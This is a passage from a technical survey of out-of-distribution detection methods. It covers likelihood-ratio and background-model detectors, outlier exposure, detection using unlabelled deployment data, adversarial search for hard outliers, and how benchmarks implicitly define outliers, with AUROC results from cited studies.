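In the last column, the two models treat backgrounds differently. PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, encodes CIFAR images in far fewer bits than Glow, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller. Dividing by its likelihood therefore penalises ordinary images more than house numbers. On LSUN, this makes a mediocre detector far worse than guessing. When both models are PixelCNN++ networks, the AUROC on LSUN is 0.929.

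PNG worsens detection in the first row, where the plain likelihood already worked well. Schirrmeister and colleagues criticise earlier work on ratios for leaving out such cases, although Serrà and colleagues did include random noise, which both the likelihood and S detect perfectly.

The best background model can also depend on the field. In an experiment with brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image was ordinary and three other types were outliers. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533, and dividing it by the likelihood under the model of general photographs raised the AUROC to 0.683. A background model trained on all four types of scan raised it to 0.783, but its training data included the outlier types.

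### A model of local features

Zhang and Wischik describe another detector, from earlier work by Mingtian Zhang, Andi Zhang and McDonagh. Its background model predicts each pixel only from nearby pixels, so it can learn textures and edges but not the arrangement of a whole picture. The model of ordinary data has no such restriction. If its density is roughly the product of a local factor and a non-local factor, dividing by the local model's density leaves the non-local factor.

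The likelihood ratio works best when outliers share their local features with ordinary images but differ in overall structure. House numbers fit that description fairly well. An unfamiliar texture or a faulty sensor might not, and the ratio could then cancel the feature that distinguishes the outlier.

Image compressors such as PNG and FLIF also predict a pixel from its neighbours, so compressed size is roughly a negative log-likelihood under a local model. Schirrmeister and colleagues get a similar effect from a single Glow network, which processes an image in three stages from fine to coarse. They keep only the last stage's contribution to the log-likelihood, which raises the AUROC on house numbers from 0.088 to 0.929.

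### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Training two generative models is expensive when all we need is their ratio. Mingtian Zhang, Andi Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, train a classifier to separate ordinary images from samples of a background distribution. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives x a probability c of being ordinary, Bayes' rule gives

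p(x) / q(x) = c / (1 − c)

where q is the background density. A classifier output of 0.9 thus means a ratio of 9.

They also add the ordinary training images to the background samples, so the background covers everything P can produce. In theory, this doesn't change the ranking of inputs. If half of the background samples are ordinary, the new ratio is p/(½p + ½q), which rises whenever p/q rises but can't exceed 2. Finally, they add the same Gaussian noise to the ordinary and background samples. This keeps the ratio defined for unfamiliar images and makes it harder for the classifier to separate the two groups by a trivial difference.

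They tried two backgrounds. One was random crops of the ordinary images, enlarged to the original size, which should preserve local features. The other was 300,000 general photographs, excluding the classes that appear in CIFAR and LSUN. The table compares the AUROCs for each background.

| Ordinary data / outliers | Enlarged crops | General images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing / handwritten digits | 0.731 | 0.973 |
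| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.950 | 0.838 |

General images are usually the better background, but not in the last two rows. Mingtian Zhang and colleagues suspect that their crops don't represent local features well enough. Enlarging a crop also blurs it, so the classifier may have learned to treat blur as a sign of an outlier. That would help it detect smooth images of house numbers, but not sharp photographs.

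### Each background model is a choice of out-distribution

Zhang and Wischik unify these methods by describing the background model as a proxy for the unknown out-distribution. Each method is then the Neyman–Pearson test for a different proxy.

| Detector | Outliers it is designed for |
|---|---|
| Density threshold | Spread uniformly over the input space |
| Ratio to perturbed data | Ordinary inputs with random errors |
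| Ratio to a compressor | Images with probability 2^(−L(x)), so mostly those that compress well for their kind |
| Ratio to general images | Photographs of any kind |
| Ratio to a local model | Ordinary textures in any arrangement |

The framework even covers a detector that flags inputs when a classifier's predictions have high entropy. Its proxy is proportional to p(x) · exp(H(x)), where H(x) is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, so it is the ordinary distribution with ambiguous inputs made more common. With ten classes, the factor exp(H(x)) ranges from 1 when the classifier is certain to 10 when it gives every class equal probability.

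The likelihood ratio is the best test for a known out-distribution, and a density threshold is the special case in which the proxy for that distribution is constant. Zhang and Wischik therefore argue that density thresholds fail because of a poor choice of proxy, whereas many papers present the ratio as a repair for a broken method. They also suggest defining the semantics of ordinary data as the features that the proxy lacks, which would make "semantic" depend on the choice of proxy too.

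The argument justifies the form of the test, but the guarantee applies only to outliers drawn from the proxy. House numbers are not CIFAR-10 photographs with random errors, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't explain why the ratio used by Ren and colleagues detects them. They also trained a classifier to separate ordinary inputs from perturbed ones, which in theory estimates the same kind of ratio. Its AUROC was 0.455 on handwritten digits and 0.508 on house numbers, compared with 0.973 and 0.931 for the ratio of two generative models. The comparison isn't clean, because they tuned the perturbation rate separately for each method, but the gap suggests that success depends not only on the choice of proxy but also on how the two generative models behave on images unlike anything in either training set.

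Researchers also disagree about whether this method belongs in the framework. Mingtian Zhang and colleagues exclude it because it splits the input into two parts, whereas their background density and remaining score are both functions of the whole input. But the detector that Ren and colleagues actually run never splits the input, and its formula has the same form as the others.

### When the proxy is wrong

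A ratio can miss outliers that a plain density threshold would catch. Let P be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the background be a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The log-ratio is

log p(x) − log q(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 2)²/2 = 2 − 2x

An ordinary input at 0, the centre of P, scores +2. An outlier at −3 scores +8, which makes it look about 400 times more ordinary. The density of P at −3 is low, but the ratio is high because the background density there is even lower. The outlier looks ordinary because it is very unlike the kind of outlier that the background describes.

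The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 5%. Both kinds of outlier are Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

| Background | Outliers around 2 | Outliers around −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian around 2 | 64% | about 0% |
| Constant (density threshold) | 52% | 85% |
| Half Gaussian around 2, half uniform from −10 to 10 | 62% | 63% |

The ratio beats the density threshold by 12 percentage points when the background is right, but misses nearly all outliers when it is wrong. Mixing a uniform distribution into the background lowers detection of the expected outliers by about two percentage points but catches most of the unexpected ones. The mixture is still an assumption about Q, and in high dimensions its uniform component would mostly cover static.

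### What the ratio fixes and what it leaves open

The ratio does remove the dependence on coordinates, as the example of the cubes showed. In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, the background model is the reference distribution μ, now stated explicitly rather than implied by the units of measurement. Mingtian Zhang and colleagues similarly interpret the ratio as the unnormalised density of a "semantic distribution".

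Trained networks have this invariance only approximately. When Ren and colleagues rescaled pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, the AUROC for separating clothing from digits fell from 0.994 to 0.936. Rescaling can't affect the exact ratio, so the difference must come from how the networks trained. The rescaled version also trained for more steps, which may account for some of the drop.

The ratio also removes features that both models represent equally well, which is why it helps so much with house numbers. But the user has to decide which features those should be. GC-content is a nuisance for recognising new bacteria, but it could be the best clue for spotting contamination from another organism. Image smoothness is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a dog, but it matters for checking whether the camera is out of focus.

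### How ratio detectors compare with others

Published comparisons place ratio detectors among the stronger methods that need no class labels, but no single background model is best in every comparison. Mingtian Zhang and colleagues collected results for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The local-feature ratio had an AUROC of 0.969, and their own classifier reached 0.982 with general images. The same comparison lists a perfect 1.000 for an ensemble of generative models, which uses no ratio. However, when Ren and colleagues ran that method themselves with five models, they measured 0.146. Results copied from one paper to another may therefore be a poor guide to which method is better.

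House numbers are also a favourable test, because they are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs and most backgrounds in these comparisons assign high likelihoods to simple images. CIFAR-100 is harder, and the classifier reaches 0.859 on it. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of two generative models stays below 0.7 with ordinary training. It rises to 0.868 when each model also trains on the other's images as outliers, and to 0.885 when class labels are available too.

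Later work applies the approach to a network's internal features instead of pixels. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) detects unfamiliar requests to language systems such as banking assistants. It measures how far a request's features are from those of nearby training requests, then subtracts half the corresponding distance to Wikipedia passages. A request is suspicious if it is far from the training data and close to Wikipedia. Lin and Gu point out that using distance to the training data alone implicitly assumes that outliers are uniformly distributed.

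Their ratio had a higher AUROC than nine other detectors on all four datasets. Its largest lead was on Snips, a dataset of voice-assistant commands, where it scored 0.980 and the next best detector scored 0.944. On the other datasets, the lead was about 0.01 or less. They also added the Wikipedia term to each of the nine detectors on one dataset, and it improved all of them. The outliers were requests of other kinds, which hardly resemble Wikipedia articles, so even a crude proxy can be better than a constant one.

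## How can outliers be specified, and what does each way achieve?

A background model describes outliers with a full density. Developers can also describe them less completely, with a set of examples, a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, a family of images to search, or a rule about what an outlier shows. All of these still rely on assumptions about the outliers that will arrive later.

### Example outliers

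Outlier exposure, a 2019 method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains a classifier on ordinary images and example outliers together. The classifier learns to label the ordinary images correctly and to give every class the same probability for the outliers, which are usually a large and varied collection of photographs. The detector then flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

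Other methods use the examples differently. One adds an extra class for them, and another trains a binary classifier to separate them from ordinary images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which score each method would reach with unlimited data and a perfect fit. The scores depend on at most two quantities:

r(x) = the probability that x is an ordinary image and not one of the example outliers

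m(x) = the highest class probability, assuming that x is ordinary

With K classes, and with higher scores now meaning more ordinary, the methods compute

binary classifier, or the extra class alone: r(x)

highest probability among the K ordinary classes, with an extra class: r(x) · m(x)

outlier exposure: r(x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

If future outliers follow the same distribution as the example outliers, r(x) is the best possible score, because it rises with p/q. The other two scores also give lower scores to images whose class is ambiguous. Suppose there are ten classes, and one image has r = 0.9 and m = 0.5 while another has r = 0.6 and m = 1. Ranking by r(x) makes the first image more ordinary, but the outlier exposure scores are 0.46 and 0.64, which reverses the order.

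Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all these methods on CIFAR-10 in the same way, with photographs from the OpenImages collection as the example outliers. The table gives the share of outliers that each detector missed at a false alarm rate of 5%. The outliers in the last column are OpenImages photographs held back from training.

| Detector | House numbers | Classrooms | Faces | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages |
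|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 47.9% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 9.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 54.1% | 3.5% |
| Extra class alone | 2.4% | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% | under 0.1% |
| Extra class, highest ordinary class | 7.5% | 0% | 6.3% | 55.2% | 1.7% |
| Separate binary classifier | 6.2% | 0% | 8.7% | 83.8% | 0% |

The example outliers help a great deal with house numbers, classrooms and faces, none of which were in the detectors' training data, but much less with CIFAR-100. The separate binary classifier detects every held-out OpenImages photograph but misses more CIFAR-100 images than a classifier trained without outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it misses 96.5% of the outliers, slightly more than the 95% that flagging images at random would miss. Since both CIFAR datasets come from the same collection, the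 network may have learned to recognise how that collection looks instead of what the pictures show.

The scores that include m(x) do better on CIFAR-100 because they don't rely entirely on the example outliers. But over five combinations of ordinary data and example outliers, the choice of score made little difference. Outlier exposure, the extra class and the binary classifier that shares a network with the ordinary classifier each missed between 18% and 20% of outliers on average, while the ordinary classifier missed 61%.

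Li and colleagues tested how closely example outliers must resemble the ones that appear later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. In a second experiment, outlier exposure improved detection for CIFAR-10 on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as examples.

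Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate on the classes it was trained to recognize. In the same experiment, its accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of the ten known classes fell by more than 10%, presumably because it had learned to assign low confidence to anything slightly unfamiliar. Li and colleagues report lower accuracy on ordinary images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw almost no such loss (95.1% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary classifier), so the loss on ordinary images probably depends on the outlier examples and the training procedure.

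### Unlabelled data from deployment

The inputs that arrive after deployment may include the very outliers that we want to catch. Nobody has labelled them, but Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, show that this doesn't have to matter. They assume that we have one sample of ordinary data and one unlabelled sample in which an unknown share π are outliers. The unlabelled inputs have density (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x), and dividing by p(x) gives

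(1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x)

If π is above zero, this ranks inputs in the same order as q(x)/p(x). We can therefore train a classifier to separate the ordinary sample from the unlabelled one. With enough data, it approaches the Neyman–Pearson test for the actual outliers, even though we know neither q nor π.

The method can find outliers where p is high. In the earlier example, P is a standard Gaussian and the outliers are packed around 0, so a density threshold flags them last. Suppose we collect 10,000 unlabelled inputs, of which 10% are outliers. About 920 of the inputs fall within 0.063 of 0, where we would expect 500 if all of them were ordinary. The excess shows that some inputs there don't come from P. As the earlier table showed, flagging this interval is the best test for these outliers.

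A single outlier near 0 gives no such clue. The method works because it learns from many inputs from the unknown source at once, then applies this to single inputs. It could also detect a camera that keeps sending the same ordinary frame, since that frame would be far too common in the unlabelled data.

Scott and Blanchard compared the method to a density threshold on standard classification datasets, with one class as the ordinary data and the other as outliers. Both detectors used kernel density estimates, which place a small Gaussian on each data point. The table gives their AUROCs.

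| Dataset | Outliers in unlabelled data | Density threshold | With unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 50% | 0.917 | 0.933 |
| Waveform | 10% | 0.824 | 0.893 |
| Splice | 50% | 0.425 | 0.946 |

The two classes in the banana dataset are fairly well separated, so a density threshold already works. In the splice dataset, many outliers lie where ordinary data are dense, and the threshold does worse than guessing.

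Most users would expect far fewer than 50% of inputs to be outliers. If only 0.1% of the 10,000 inputs in the Gaussian example were outliers, we would expect about 504 inputs near 0 instead of 500, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 22. Scott and Blanchard prove a bound that weakens as outliers get rarer. If the false alarm rate is within budget, the detector's miss rate on outliers exceeds the lowest possible one by at most 1/π times the corresponding excess on the unlabelled data. An excess of one percentage point on the unlabelled data could mean ten points on the outliers when π is 10%, and 100 points when π is 1%, so in the second case the bound guarantees nothing.

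When the unlabelled data contain no outliers, the classifier tries to separate two identical distributions and its output is arbitrary. To prevent this, Scott and Blanchard mix a small number of uniformly distributed artificial inputs into the unlabelled sample. If there are no real outliers, the artificial ones turn the detector into a density threshold, but enough real outliers will outweigh them. The developer has to choose a distribution for the artificial inputs, though it need not be uniform.

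We can also check whether the unlabelled data contain outliers. In the Gaussian example, the detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs but 9.2% of unlabelled ones. If π is the share of outliers in the unlabelled data, the detector can flag at most 0.05(1 − π) + π of that data, which happens when it catches every outlier. So π must be at least (0.092 − 0.05)/0.95, or 4.4%. The true share is 10%. With real data, the bound needs a margin for sampling error.

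The guarantees also assume that the mixture stays the same. Scott and Blanchard ensured this by splitting one dataset in half, using one half as unlabelled data and the other for testing. In deployment, the outliers may change, and a detector that learned from outliers around 3 ranks inputs around −3 as the least suspicious. Ordinary data may change too, and the classifier will pick up any difference between the two samples, including harmless ones such as new lighting.

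### Searching a family for the worst case

An engineer may know how outliers could vary without having an example of every variation. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe such variation with a function g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. One version of g rotates, shifts, scales and shears a given house number by amounts that z sets. Another uses z to set the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third is an image generator that they trained on house numbers, so it can produce house numbers that nobody photographed.

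They then search each family for the image with the lowest detector score. The search is a random walk that visits a point z with probability proportional to

exp(−s(g(z)) / T)

where s is the detector score, with higher scores again meaning more suspicious, and T is a positive constant. The walk favours low scores but sometimes moves to a higher one, which helps it leave a shallow dip and find a deeper one. It needs only the detector's scores, not its internal workings.

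The table shows how this affected four detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. The "pixel changes" column shows results for a more traditional attack, which can change each pixel value by at most 1% of its range. ATOM is related to outlier exposure but also trains on deliberately altered outliers. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the known classes, and CSI uses features that a network learned without labels. All figures are AUROCs for the worst images found, except in the first column.

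| Detector | Original house numbers | Pixel changes | Rotated, shifted or stretched | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

The detectors perform almost identically on the original images. We expect some decline in the other columns, since they compare the worst outliers with random ordinary images, but the detectors decline in different places. Unlike CSI, ATOM resists pixel changes, but CSI does much better on generated house numbers. When the outliers are faces, CSI's AUROC on generated images is only 0.484, compared with 0.771 for ATOM.

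A detector that withstands one family of outliers may therefore fail on another. Yoon and colleagues report that detectors trained to withstand small pixel changes were still vulnerable to rotation and shifting. They suggest that CSI handles rotated and recoloured images well because its training used similar changes. The detector CEDA had an AUROC of 0.987 on the original house numbers, but the search found a generated house number that CEDA scored as more ordinary than all 10,000 ordinary test images.

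Worst-case search suits applications with an adversary, or with known sources of variation such as camera position. It is a concrete version of the game that El-Yaniv and Nisenson studied, in which the adversary may choose only from a restricted set of outliers. But the search can miss failures within the family, and it doesn't test outliers outside it. The developer also has to make sure that every image in the family is an outlier.

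### A rule about meaning

Many benchmarks define outliers by their content. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which uses the OpenOOD benchmark, focuses on cases where ordinary data and outliers share no class labels. Under this definition, a photograph of an aeroplane is an outlier for a classifier of cats and dogs, but a blurred photograph of a cat is not.

This is close to what many users want, because the classifier has no correct answer for the aeroplane but may well have one for the blurred cat. It is also a version of the assumption that outliers never overlap with ordinary data, which removes the trade-off between kinds of outlier.

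The ordinary data don't determine the rule. For example, photographs of cats and dogs don't determine whether a wolf counts as a dog or a cartoon cat counts as a cat. The rule can also count kinds of input as ordinary that are missing from the training data. If cartoon cats are ordinary, a false alarm rate measured on held-out photographs may be far below the true rate.

Li and colleagues illustrate the gap between density and meaning with an imaginary dataset of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, any one breed of dog is 100 times rarer than any one breed of cat. Under an accurate model of the breeds, every dog therefore looks more like an outlier than any cat. That difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other animals. A model of the two species would be more useful for that purpose, though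 the finer model might be better for detecting unfamiliar breeds. They conclude that the right level of detail depends on how the user defines an outlier.

The rule is also hard to apply consistently to real datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues used celebrity faces as outliers for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, because "man" and "woman" are classes in CIFAR-100. Photographs often contain several objects, some of which may belong to known classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that more than half of the images in some widely used outlier datasets for ImageNet show objects from ImageNet's own classes. Tests on these datasets penalize a detector for correctly accepting such images.

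A rule about labels excludes the stuck camera, as the assumption of disjoint supports does. It also excludes images from a new hospital scanner, even though the classifier handles them badly, because they still show known classes.

### Do classifier-based detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on the ordinary classes is not well suited to applying a rule about meaning, because it only has to learn what distinguishes those classes from each other. A network that separates cars from trucks need not learn what separates both from dogs. In one of their experiments, such a network labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled actual trucks.

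Most classifier-based detectors fall into two groups. Detectors that use the output probabilities test, in effect, whether the classifier is uncertain about which label to choose. Detectors that use internal features test whether those features are far from the ones seen in training. Neither group tests whether the input came from a different distribution.

Their evidence against the first group comes from 14 ImageNet models and three outlier datasets. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a threshold on the highest class probability missed 66.5% of outliers on average. Ordinary images can also be ambiguous, since many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues tested only these photographs against outliers from new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters doesn't solve the problem either, because that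 uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, even though outliers don't become any rarer.

For the second group, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as outliers. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. To measure how well the features of larger networks can distinguish outliers from ordinary images, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both. Even with the largest network they tried, this classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1 on ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of photographs from new classes. They call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses the same features, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better.

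Feature selection experiments give direct evidence that detectors need information about Q. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated a given set of outliers from ordinary data raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that suited one outlier dataset made detection worse on others, so we can't choose them using ordinary data alone.

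Training on more varied data does help, and one reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that the models have already seen images much like the outliers. Detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which is where the ImageNet-OOD photographs come from, while their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Pre-training can thus supply information about Q without anyone intending it to.

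One of their examples shows how much the definition of an outlier matters. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as outliers. Probability-based detectors missed at least 95% of these pairs, no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so if outliers are defined by meaning, the pairs are not outliers and a detector should accept them.

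Krumpl and colleagues provide a partial test of the claim about label uncertainty. If a detector only recognised inputs that are hard to classify, it should be poor at distinguishing outliers from ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. The highest class probability shows this weakness. Its AUROC was 0.907 when the outliers were compared with correctly classified ordinary images, but 0.677 when they were compared with misclassified ones. GRAM, a detector that uses features from many layers of the network, scored 0.897 in both cases. So some detectors respond to more than label uncertainty, although this doesn't show that they respond to the right differences for every kind of outlier.

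Balachandran responds directly to Li and colleagues but describes the two papers as complementary. Balachandran started with a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos were the outliers. The underlying model had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of ordinary data contained them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A failure like this comes from a mistake in the benchmark and is simple to fix, unlike the limitation Li and colleagues describe.

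With the mistake corrected, Balachandran still found a gap like the one they report. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers separated them from ordinary inputs with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without access to outliers closed the gap. The preprint has a single author and focuses on one family of detectors, but the result supports the view that features often contain the information needed to detect outliers and that ordinary data don't show where to find it.

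### Benchmarks specify outliers too

People who build a benchmark choose which outliers count, usually without presenting the choice as an assumption. For example, averaging the AUROC over eight outlier datasets in effect makes an equal mixture of the eight the out-distribution, so a method designed to do well on that benchmark is designed for that mixture.

Tuning can give a detector the same information. If developers tune a detector on the outliers used in the final test, the result reveals little about how it handles other outliers. The OD-test, proposed by Shafaei and colleagues in 2018, therefore uses three datasets: ordinary data, outliers for tuning, and different outliers for testing. This better tests how a detector handles unfamiliar outliers, but somebody still has to choose both sets of outliers. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned several of their detectors on a held-out set that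 included outliers.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network (the conference abstract says 54), all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. The eight outlier datasets fall into four groups: photographs similar to ImageNet's, less similar photographs, simple greyscale images of digits and clothing, and artificial test images. No detector was consistently best. SCALE had the best average rank, which was about fifth out of 21.

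In the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. An interaction, such as "detector and model", measures how much the effect of one depends on the other.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Group of outliers | 34.2% |
| Detector and model | 21.1% |
| Model | 9.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Detector and group of outliers | 5.3% |
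| Model and group of outliers | 3.4% |
| All three together | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The largest share arises because some outliers are harder for every detector, which affects the scores but not the ranking. Changes in the ranking from one group of outliers to another appear mainly in the 5.3%. That share is small, but so is the 7.1% that reflects consistent differences between detectors, which makes a detector's overall rank an unreliable guide to its rank on a particular group.

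The interaction between detector and model was four times as large as the one between detector and outliers, so detector rankings in this study depended more on how the network was trained than on which outliers were used in testing. One modern training recipe raised the network's accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% but lowered the average AUROC from 0.891 to 0.743. The impossibility results don't explain that drop, because they concern the choice among detectors for a given P, and here P and the outliers stayed the same while the features changed.

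The study may understate the effect of the outliers, since eight datasets in four groups are a small sample of what a detector could encounter. The shares also depend on which groups the analysis includes. Without the photographs most similar to ImageNet's, the share due to the group of outliers falls from 34% to 7%, and the share due to the interaction between detector and model rises to about a third.
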